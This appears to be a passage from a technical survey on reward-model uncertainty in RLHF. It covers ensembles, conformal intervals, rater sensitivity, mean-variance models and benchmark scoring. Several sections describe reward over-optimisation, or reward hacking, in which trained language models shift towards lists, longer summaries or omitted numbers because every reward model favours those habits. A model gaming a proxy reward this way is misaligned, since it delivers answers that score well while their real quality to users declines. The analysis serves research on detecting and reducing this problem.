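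Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, got better results in a synthetic test. A reward model with 7 billion parameters played the part of human raters. Its choices, with a quarter of them flipped in some runs to imitate disagreement, trained five much smaller reward models that differed only in random settings. The researchers then combined the five scores in three ways:

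| Five members' scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These scores are invented. If the answer in the top row is bad and only one member gives it a low score, the mean still ranks it above the answer in the middle row, while the other two rules do not.

In the experiment, best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers did not over-optimise under either cautious rule, but it did under the mean when labels were flipped. All three rules improved the final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 75% with flipped labels and about 30% without. When the researchers trained a language model on the scores with reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving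 away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three linear heads on a shared language model also reduced over-optimisation in a similar synthetic test, using far fewer computing resources than three separate models.

The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula for a cautious score:

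−β ln( average of e^(−r/β) )

The average is over the members' scores r. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, a β of 1 gives 0.58.

The normal version can be too cautious. These scores have a variance of 4, so with β at 0.4 it gives them a value of −2, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default because a few members aren't enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even an estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five members and 32% with 20. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they stress that the penalty is useful only if the spread tracks the real uncertainty.

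### Errors that all members share

In the last row of the table above, all five members overrate the answer, and every rule accepts it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this happens with real preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. They disagreed more when the researchers trained a language model on one reward model's scores.

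Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In a test on Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble with five separate runs. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about similar members. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of their errors. Over-optimisation during reinforcement learning appeared greater when a separate language model was the judge.

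Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared faults. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data, but about half of the language model's answers after it was trained on the ensemble's scores. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member rewarded these habits, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

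Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.3. The spread between members reflects only the individual part, so it gives an uncertainty of about 0.3. The real error of a five-member average is √(0.5² + 0.3²/5), or 0.52, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5. Having only a few harnesses limits the reliability of a model ranking in the same way. Using members from different pretraining runs helps because it turns some of the shared error into individual error, which shows up in the spread and shrinks with averaging.

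Coste and colleagues may have seen fewer of these faults because they used a reward model in place of people. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, so their more cautious conclusion seems the better guide to practice.

### Conformal intervals under optimisation

Conformal intervals have one clear advantage over an ensemble's spread. They depend on measured errors, so a fault that every reward model shares will widen them, as long as it appears in the held-out answers. Pan and colleagues compared their method with dropout, ensembles and other conformal methods on three sets of rated answers. Each method picked the half of the test answers that it was most certain about, and the researchers measured how well its scores predicted the ratings of that half. The table gives R², where 1 is a perfect prediction:

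| Dataset | Random half | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Best other method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

R² is an awkward measure here because each method picks a different half of the answers. On HelpSteer, the half that dropout picked had 28% less squared error than a random half, but its R² was barely higher because its ratings varied less. The new method also had the lowest errors on two other measures, which makes its lead more convincing. But the results have no error bars, and none of the three measures is coverage, which a conformal interval is supposed to guarantee.

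In their abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking, but their experiments cover only prediction on fixed data. They acknowledge in their limitations that they have yet to run tests during reinforcement learning, and that the intervals may become unreliable if the answers change a lot during training. Their results therefore don't resolve the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

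Pan and colleagues propose a training method that works on groups of answers to the same prompt. A standard method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, so the free constant cancels. In the paper's illustration, a wordy answer with an inflated score of 20 raises the group average to 9, so a good answer with a score of 8 gets a negative result. Pan and colleagues' method reduces the influence of answers with wide intervals. Their formula divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation, but for a normal distribution that width is 3.29 standard deviations. The formula therefore doubles the standard deviation and discounts uncertain answers more heavily than its own assumptions justify.

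The coverage guarantee weakens as the language model's answers change. Eisenstein and colleagues observed a shift towards lists. Suppose a reward model's intervals cover 93% of other answers but only 55% of lists. If 8% of the held-out answers are lists, overall coverage is 90%. Once half of the language model's answers are lists, coverage falls to 74%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

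*C-GRPO* (2026) proves a limit on this loss. Apart from a small correction for the size of the held-out set, coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any group of answers. If lists are the only change in the example, the distance is 0.42, so the guarantee drops from 90% to 48%. The paper calibrated intervals on school mathematics with a target of 88%, and coverage stayed above the proven minimum even on graduate-level science questions. That test changed the questions, so it doesn't measure how far coverage falls when optimisation changes the answers in whatever direction raises the score.

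Another approach is to recalibrate during training. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to held-out answers of the kinds that the language model now produces more often. In the example, errors on lists would count about six times as much as before, and the intervals would widen. The method also compares answers in pairs and gives less weight to pairs with wide intervals, which can change whether training encourages or discourages an answer. In the paper's illustration, three answers have true rewards of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40, but their intervals are centred on 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. Using the centres alone would slightly discourage the second answer, even though it is the best. The pairwise method slightly encourages it, but still favours the first answer much more.

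In their experiments, average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks was 5.2% higher, in relative terms, than with the strongest comparable method, and 7.0% higher on unfamiliar ones. These gains are evidence for the whole training procedure, not specifically for the coverage of its intervals. The reweighting assumes that answers which look alike to the judge have the same average quality as before. Over-optimisation can break that assumption if the language model learns to write lists that look as good as the old ones but contain less.

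The most direct check is to have people rate a fresh sample of answers from the optimised language model and count how many ratings fall inside their intervals. If the true coverage is 90%, an estimate from 200 independent ratings has a standard error of 2.1 points, which is small enough to distinguish 90% from 74%. If the developer uses best-of-n, the sample should consist of the answers that best-of-n selects. If the reward model was trained on comparisons, people should compare fresh pairs of answers instead, to check whether answers that the model prefers with 80% probability still win about 80% of the time.

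## Learning rewards from raters and rating scales that differ

Standard reward models treat every recorded preference as if it came from the same typical person. In real preference data, some raters read both answers carefully, others click through quickly, and some want different things from an answer. PRISM, a public dataset used in two of the studies below, has ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Pooling such raters distorts the gaps between rewards and can put answers in the wrong order. An ensemble trained on the pooled data won't reveal this, because every member learns the same distortion.

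### What pooling does to reward gaps

A common extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each rater j a sensitivity, β_j:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β_j(r_A − r_B))

In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of the rater's reliability or expertise. A rater with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer.

Suppose one rater has a sensitivity of 2, another has a sensitivity of 0.5, and each labels half of the comparisons:

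| True gap | Better answer chosen, sensitivity 2 | Better answer chosen, sensitivity 0.5 | Pooled | Gap in a pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 1.11 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 90.8% | 2.28 |

The second gap is really 3 times the first, but the pooled fit estimates it as only 2.06 times as large. The value 1.11 isn't wrong in itself, because the unit of reward is arbitrary, but the ratio between the gaps should not change with the unit. The less sensitive rater still makes mistakes on the larger gap, so the pooled votes are less one-sided than they should be. A language model trained on these rewards will receive too little reward for large improvements compared with small ones.

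The answers stay in the correct order here because both raters judged the same pairs. Suppose instead that answer A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 3, but only the first rater compared A with C and only the second compared B with C. The apparent gaps are 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so the pooled fit ranks A above B, although B is better by 2. More labels from the same two raters would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

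More sensitive raters don't always provide more information. A single choice provides β²p(1 − p) units of information about a gap, where p is the probability of choosing the better answer. At a gap of 1, a choice by the first rater provides about seven times as much information as a choice by the second. At a gap of 3, a choice by the second rater provides almost four times as much as a choice by the first, because the first rater picks the better answer nearly every time, which reveals little about how much better it is.

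### Estimating rewards and reliability together

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate rewards and sensitivities from the same comparisons. The reward comes from a linear head, θᵀφ, where φ is the embedding. Raters don't each get a separate sensitivity. It depends on their characteristics x, such as age and education:

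β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γᵀψ(x)

The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, and the coefficients γ are estimated. The first term has no coefficient, which fixes the scale and sign. Without this constraint, predictions would stay the same if every reward were doubled and every sensitivity halved, or if the signs of both were reversed. The choice of ψ₀ therefore helps determine which raters count as reliable. This matters in the paper's simulation, where half of the raters tend to prefer the worse answer.

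Estimating either θ or γ is a well-behaved problem when the other is fixed, but estimating both at once is not. The algorithm therefore alternates between a small step to improve θ and a small step to improve γ. The researchers prove that it converges to the right values if it starts close enough to them and the two sets of parameters don't interact too strongly. The published update steps omit ψ₀, apparently by mistake, so implementations should restore it.

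With many comparisons, the estimated reward is approximately normal around the true one, with variance

φᵀ( I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ )⁻¹φ / n

Here n is the number of comparisons and I_θθ is the information that each one would provide about θ if the sensitivities were known. The subtracted term is the information lost by estimating γ from the same data. Leaving it out would make the interval too narrow.

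Suppose each of the two raters above makes 200 comparisons at a true gap of 1, and the first rater's sensitivity is fixed at 2 to set the unit. If the second rater's sensitivity were known, the standard error of the gap would be 0.102. If it has to be estimated, the second rater's choices provide no information about the gap, and the standard error rises to 0.109. With gaps of several sizes, those choices would still help estimate the gaps' relative sizes.

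The simulations tested how often the 95% intervals contained the true values:

| Comparisons | Coverage for parameters | Coverage for rewards, four test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 91.7% to 94.3% |
| 400 | 94.8% | 92.2% to 92.3% |
| 600 | 95.2% | 94.9% to 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues describe the reward coverage as close to 95%. With 400 comparisons, it falls nearly 3 points short, far more than the standard errors they report, although the shortfall disappears at 600. The simulated model had only five parameters, so even the smallest simulation had 40 comparisons per parameter. Their application to PRISM had about 33,800 training comparisons for 2,048 reward weights and 37 rater coefficients, or 16 per parameter. Coverage could well be worse there, and nobody can check it because the true rewards are unknown.

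The PRISM results suggest that sensitivity varies with background. People aged 35 to 44 were 0.188 more sensitive than the baseline group, with an interval of 0.183 to 0.192, and people who were unsure whether they had used language models directly were 0.079 less sensitive. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats all 42,306 comparisons as independent even though each person supplied about 28 of them, often from scores for several answers to one prompt. If comparisons by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the formula for grouped questions would make the intervals nearly twice as wide.

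Their test of whether one answer's reward is higher than another's probably errs in the other direction. The researchers add the two rewards' variances, treating the errors as independent because the answers come from different language models. But both rewards depend on the same estimated θ, so their errors are related even if the answers are not. In the earlier example of a Bayesian linear head, with embeddings of 3 and 2, this calculation would give the gap a standard deviation of 0.36 instead of 0.10. The researchers used the test to compare Zephyr-7B and Dolly-v2-7B on 805 prompts, counting ties as half a win. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. They present this as a demonstration of the method, which is sensible because intervals that are too wide would turn real differences into ties.

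They also used the lower end of each answer's interval to choose the best of up to 128 answers. In 17 of 20 comparisons, a separate reward model scored answers chosen this way higher than answers chosen by estimated reward. For ordinary best-of-n, the improvement was between 0.7% and 2.2%, with no error bars.

### Putting choices, ratings and attributes on one scale

PRISM's raters gave scores from 0 to 100, which Liu and colleagues converted into choices. A pair of answers scored 95 and 10 therefore counts the same as a pair scored 80 and 78. Using the scores directly keeps this information but requires a description of how each rater uses the scale. One approach is to assume that each answer has a single reward, r, and to treat each kind of data as a different noisy measurement of it:

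| Data | Link to the reward | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Probability depends on β(r_A − r_B) | A sensitivity for each rater |
| Score from 0 to 100 | Score = αr + b + noise | A slope, an offset and a noise level for each rater |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | Grade is at least k if r + noise exceeds threshold c_k | Four thresholds, which may differ between raters |
| Scores for separate attributes | r = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … | A weight for each attribute |

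The analyst then looks for the rewards and added parameters that make the combined data most probable. This works only if the datasets share some answers or if one reward function applies equally well to all of them.

Using separate thresholds for each rater prevents an answer from looking worse than it is because it happened to get strict raters. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an answer has a reward of 1. A rater whose threshold for the top grade is 1.5 will give it that grade 31% of the time, and one whose threshold is 2.5 will do so 7% of the time.

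Scores also reveal a rater's slope (how many points their scores rise per unit of reward) and noise separately, while choices reveal only the ratio of slope to noise, which is the rater's sensitivity. For example, a rater with a slope of 20 points and noise of 20 points will make the same choices as one with a slope of 5 and noise of 5. A rater with a steep slope can still be unreliable if their noise is large.

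Most raters give too few scores to estimate their slope and offset well. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) therefore uses partial pooling, which pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters.

On 1,394 PRISM raters, the typical error in predicting held-out scores was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the single line, with an interval of 7.6% to 9.4%. Much of the improvement comes from learning that some people give higher scores in general, since adjusting the offsets helped even after Raj scrambled the rewards. An offset cancels when the same person compares two answers, and a positive slope can't change their order, so the reward model ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly with and without the correction. The correction is useful when a developer needs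 the size of a score, but it isn't needed for choosing between answers.

Raj also tested whether six background characteristics could substitute for a rater's identity. Only gender had a detectable effect on offsets, explaining 1.8% of their variation, and no characteristic had a detectable effect on slopes. Slopes and sensitivities aren't the same, but this result from the same dataset is another reason to doubt the very precise demographic effects described above.

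Attribute scores raise a different problem, which is how to weight them. If answer A gets 4 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and B gets 3 and 4, then A leads by 3.6 to 3.2 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but B leads by 3.5 to 3 with equal weights. A developer can choose the weights directly or estimate them from choices between answers. Errors in the estimated weights widen the reward's interval, just as errors in estimated sensitivities do.

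### Predicting a mean and a variance

When raters split 60–40 between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model records a gap of 0.41. That could mean that the answers are almost equally good, or that one of them is much better for most people and much worse for the rest. Some researchers therefore train models to predict a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. If the values that raters place on answers follow normal distributions, then

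P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In an early design, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) further trained existing reward models with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a dataset of direct scores for attributes of answers such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Their model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, then combines the attributes with weights.

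They tried two ways of training it. Maximum likelihood uses the penalty

ln s + (R − μ)² / 2s²

for each recorded score R. If similar answers got scores of 2, 4, 2 and 4, the penalty would be lowest at a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The alternative draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from R. On average that penalty equals (R − μ)² + s², so training always pushes s towards zero. The researchers prove this and report that s fell to around 0.01.

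Yet the second version did best on RewardBench, scoring 92.9, compared with 91.7 for maximum likelihood, 92.0 for a version that predicted no variance and 92.5 for the model Lou and colleagues started from. The headline result is therefore no evidence that the predicted variances are accurate. Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version in their experiments on uncertainty. A language model they trained with reinforcement learning, without penalising uncertain answers, beat its starting point 60.2% of the time. Adding a penalty improved that win rate significantly.

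The penalty may work for a different reason than the design suggests. The variance was supposed to represent the randomness of human preferences, but it was much larger than usual on multiplication problems such as 233 × 6,124, where people who check the answer won't disagree. The variance there seems to measure how unfamiliar the problem is to the reward model, which makes it a useful warning but a poor measure of disagreement among raters. The model's total uncertainty is also an unweighted sum of the attributes' variances. If verbosity had a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.1, it would add 1 to this total but only 0.01 to the variance of the reward.

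### Why choices are not enough, and what anchors add

Choices between pairs of answers can't determine both the means and the variances of the answers' rewards. A gap of 1 between mean rewards, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, gives an 84% preference, and so does a gap of 10 with standard deviations of 6 and 8. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all preference probabilities unchanged.

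The ambiguity is even greater because each prompt could have its own multiplier as well as its own constant. Two answers to a prompt give only one preference probability, but they have two unknown means and two unknown standard deviations. Even after fixing the zero and the unit, a prompt needs at least four answers to have as many probabilities as unknowns. In practice, models rely on the assumption that similar prompts and answers have similar values.

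Fang and colleagues add two labels for each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low bar, τ₁, and a high bar, τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores (values of Φ⁻¹) for the probabilities of clearing each bar, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

With the bars at −1 and 1, two answers might differ like this:

| | Above the low bar | Above the high bar | Mean | Standard deviation |
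|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 97.7% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer B | 84.1% | 50% | 1 | 2 |

Both answers clear the high bar half the time, but B fails the low bar much more often, so raters must disagree more about B. One bar would not be enough to show this, because many combinations of mean and standard deviation give the same 50% pass rate.

The model trains on the choices and the anchor labels together. In a simulation where both came from the same known distributions, it recovered the means and the standard deviations, which a model trained only on choices could not do. The researchers then trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. With a language model of 1 billion parameters as the starting point, accuracy on RewardBench was:

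| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Two anchors, labels from Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 8,000 pairs | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 9,000 pairs | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, 20,000 pairs | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| PersonalLLM, 40,000 pairs | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% |

Predicting a variance without anchors lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, and adding anchors more than recovered the loss. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the two-anchor model's advantage over Bradley–Terry was at most 1.3 points. The anchored models also performed better when the researchers used them to train a language model, as judged by a larger reward model. Choosing answers by a low quantile of the predicted distribution worked better than choosing by a high one.

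It is less clear that the anchors measured human disagreement, because the labels came from models. A Skywork reward model or DeepSeek models acting as judges scored the answers, with the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of their scores. Each source gave each answer one fixed score, so the anchor labels reflect how well the new model can predict that score. The proof, however, assumes that anchors and choices reflect the same underlying opinions. The vote data have problems too, because PersonalLLM's votes come from ten reward models and the researchers discarded every pair with an exactly even split, where disagreement is greatest.

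The accuracy gains may also come from learning from a better model, since the Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry models didn't get those labels, and the test would have been fairer if they had. Copying can't explain all of the gains, because one 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.8% with labels from a DeepSeek judge that scored 81.7%. The mathematics of the two anchors is sound, but a convincing test of whether they measure disagreement would need several people to grade each answer against the same two anchors.

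### Disagreement or carelessness

A careful rater with unusual preferences can have a low estimated sensitivity. Suppose most raters value accuracy and warmth equally, while a minority value accuracy as much but dislike warmth just as strongly. When one answer is more accurate and warmer by equal amounts, the majority prefer it and the minority are indifferent. When it is more accurate but equally colder, the reverse is true. If a developer fits one shared reward that matches the majority, the minority's estimated sensitivity will be zero and the fit will treat their choices as noise, even though their preferences are consistent. This could also explain some of the low "rationality" that Liu, Lu and Sun attribute to certain groups.

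Easy comparisons help identify careless raters. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards and workers' reliability together, describes an older model, Crowd-BT, that in effect mixes choices based on the true rewards with choices based on their opposites. A rater who clicks at random on a fifth of comparisons will get a tenth of all comparisons wrong even when the answers are obvious. By contrast, a rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 will be wrong 18% of the time at a reward gap of 3 but less than 1% of the time at a gap of 10. Persistent errors on obvious pairs therefore suggest inattention, as long as the pairs are obvious to everyone, such as a correct sum and an incorrect one.

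Repeating a comparison is more direct. The vote is 50–50 if half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B, but also if everyone chooses at random. If asked again later, raters with consistent preferences would all repeat their choices, while those choosing at random would do so half the time. Twenty repeated comparisons are enough to detect complete carelessness, because someone choosing at random would match at least 15 of their earlier choices only about 2% of the time. The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't just remember what they chose.

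*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the types of rater in a mixed population, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if raters chose at random. The full rankings distinguish the two cases, because nobody ranks B first, whereas random rankings would put it first a third of the time.

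Rater identities can provide some of the same information, because they show which choices came from the same person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses rater identities to learn a small set of reward functions and how much weight each rater gives to each one. In the example above, it could learn one function for accuracy and another for warmth, and give the minority a negative weight on warmth. The method can't do this with a dataset that keeps only the majority vote for each pair.

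Once an analyst has identified careless raters, giving their choices less weight brings the estimate closer to the intended reward. When raters really disagree, the developer first has to decide which reward is intended. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey lists options including an average across raters, a separate reward for each subgroup and a personalised reward. An average reward can have a very narrow uncertainty interval and still describe almost nobody, for example when half of the users love an answer and the other half hate it.

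## Measuring a reward model on several benchmarks

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark scores, but scores from different benchmarks are hard to combine. One benchmark offers the reward model two answers to choose from and another offers four. Some of the labels are wrong, and each benchmark has its own way of averaging over categories. Even a precise score may be a poor guide, because some high-scoring reward models give poor results when used to train language models.

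### What the main benchmarks contain

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* from pairs of answers in which one is better for a checkable reason, such as working code paired with buggy code. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses new questions from real users and tests whether a reward model can pick the one right answer out of four. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on votes from Chatbot Arena and another based on questions with checkable answers.

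| | Items | Task | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Pick the better answer | Existing datasets, checked by people |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Mostly, pick the right answer out of four | Varies by domain: language models, programs, manual checks |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 pairs | Pick the answer the user preferred | Votes by 6,120 people |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Pick a right answer | Answer keys and automatic tests |

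The exception in RewardBench 2 is a domain called Ties, with questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

Several new benchmarks from 2026 are more specialized. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, collected 2,830 pairs in which both answers are good but only one meets a particular user's wishes. The best reward model they tested reached 75.9% in its strongest domain. *PRMB* (2026) covers counselling, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers law, and *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) compares whole rankings of written answers instead of pairs. The general benchmarks remain in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) includes RewardBench 2, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on the original RewardBench as close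 to saturation.

### Scores above chance

A reward model that chose at random would score 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. The correction for guessing on a quiz also works here. If p is the accuracy and c is the chance level, the score above chance is

(p − c) / (1 − c)

and the standard error is the ordinary one divided by 1 − c. Suppose a reward model has these two results:

| Test | Accuracy | Score above chance | Standard error |
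|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs | 85% | 0.70 | 0.013 |
| 400 best-of-four items | 60% | 0.47 | 0.033 |

Even with both scores rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1, they don't measure the same thing. An accuracy of 85% on pairs, which rescales to 0.70, means odds of 5.67 to 1 in favour of the right answer. If the same reward model faces three wrong answers, each as plausible as the one in the pair, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the odds 5.67 to 3. The reward model then picks the right answer 65% of the time, which rescales to 0.54. The format alone could therefore explain 0.16 of the 0.23 difference in the table. The remaining 0.07 is about two standard errors.

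Scores depend on difficulty even when the format is the same. ArmoRM, the top model in Lambert and colleagues' results, scored 96.9% on the Chat section of RewardBench and 76.8% on Chat Hard. Both sections use pairs, but many Chat pairs compare answers from a strong language model and a much weaker one, while Chat Hard includes polished answers to the wrong question. Malik and colleagues found that reward models have more trouble spotting factual errors that language models make naturally than errors the language models were prompted to make. Scores also depend on the source of the answers, because reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from.

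Chance can also be the wrong zero point for a reward model's score. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, lists a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just prefers the longer answer. It agreed with 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On the pairs with checkable answers, it scored 46%. If chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the baseline's score on human votes is about 0.20, so a reward model with that score may only be favoring longer answers.

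The standard errors in the table assume independent items, but RewardBench's code section contains the same 164 problems in six programming languages. If results on versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for grouped questions makes that section's error bar about 1.6 times as wide.

### Wrong labels

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's pair labels are wrong at random, and a reward model picks the better answer 90% of the time. It agrees with the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), so it scores 82%. If a is the true accuracy, e the share of wrong labels and s the score, then

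s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e  and  a = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the labels as the imperfect judge. With a set of four answers, the same reward model would get a slightly different score, 81.3%, if one of the other three answers is really the best when the label is wrong and the reward model's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers.

Nobody knows e exactly. Suppose someone rechecks 200 randomly chosen pairs and finds 20 wrong labels, which puts e at 10% with a standard error of 2.1 points. The variance of the corrected accuracy is

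[ s(1 − s)/n + (2a − 1)² Var(e) ] / (1 − 2e)²

With 3,000 pairs, the standard error is 2.3 points and the interval runs from 85.5% to 94.5%. Treating the 10% as exact would narrow the interval to between 88.3% and 91.7%. Adding pairs to the benchmark could not bring the standard error below 2.1 points, but rechecking more labels would. Redrawing e and s many times, as for a judge's error rates, would also let the interval be asymmetrical.

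Uncertainty about e affects comparisons less. If two reward models score 4 points apart on the same labels, the corrected gap is 5 points, and it stays between 4.5 and 5.6 as e varies across its whole interval.

Errors that a reward model shares with the labels are more troublesome. If the reward model in the example made all its mistakes on the mislabelled pairs, it would score 100%, and the correction would raise that to 112.5%. A milder version of this problem could be affecting RewardBench 2, whose factuality labels come from GPT-4o. Malik and colleagues dropped about 30% of the items because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the labels. Reward models they trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored 74.3% on factuality, compared with 62.9% for models trained from the same starting point on another dataset. The GPT-4o data may teach factual accuracy better, or the reward models may have learned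 some of GPT-4o's mistakes. People would have to recheck the labels to find out.

Scores on human votes need a different interpretation, because a user who prefers the less popular answer hasn't made an error. Lambert and colleagues cite ceilings of 60–70% on older preference datasets because raters disagree. If, for illustration, 70% of users preferred the more popular answer in every pair, a reward model that always picked that answer would score 70%. Athene-RM-70B, which scored 66.6% on PPE's hard prompts, would be picking it 91% of the time. A reward model that scores in the sixties on human votes may therefore be as good as one that scores in the nineties on buggy code.

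### Settings that move the score

Reward models normally produce a score without random sampling, so repeating a test should give the same result. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a case where it didn't. A user used RewardBench's software to test a reward model on pairs from another dataset, UltraFeedback, and changed only the batch size, the number of items processed together. Accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

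The software's maintainers found several causes. One type of model gave different scores to five copies of the same text in one batch. In another case, the software cut off the end of long answers, including the marker where the reward model produces its score. The user had also formatted the conversations wrongly for that model. After the maintainers changed how the software shortened and padded texts, accuracy with the wrong format still ranged from 46.5% to 47.9%. A stronger reward model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size increased from 1 to 20, a net change of 11 pairs out of 985.

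Interconnects concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable on most results of this kind. If settings move a score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of an 85% score on 3,000 pairs rises from 0.65 to 1.2 points. Using the same settings for every reward model removes only part of this error, because the settings affect each model differently. Running each model at a few batch sizes takes little compute and gives a direct estimate of the variation.

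Larger differences arise when researchers change a benchmark but keep its name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 and takes 100 items from each of the other five for its own method to learn from. That leaves 60 items on precise instructions, where the standard error of a score near 50% is 6.5 points. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, turn the sets of four into pairs. One of their reward models, RRM-32B, scores 88.5% in that form. The leading score in Malik and colleagues' paper, 84.1%, was for the harder best-of-four format.

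### Averages over unequal categories

The overall score on RewardBench 2 is a plain average of six domain scores, although the domains have between 102 and 495 items. Averaging over items instead gives different results. Here the standard errors are in brackets, and the calculation treats the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy:

| Reward model | Average of domains | Average over items |
|---|---|---|
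| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% (1.1) | 88.7% (0.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5% (1.1) | 80.4% (0.9) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% (1.2) | 84.5% (0.8) |

The second and third models change places depending on the weighting. Gemini leads by about a point, well within the error, when each domain counts equally, but trails by 4 points when each item counts equally. It is much better at mathematics and precise instructions, which have few items, and much worse at Focus, the largest domain, which tests whether an answer stays on topic.

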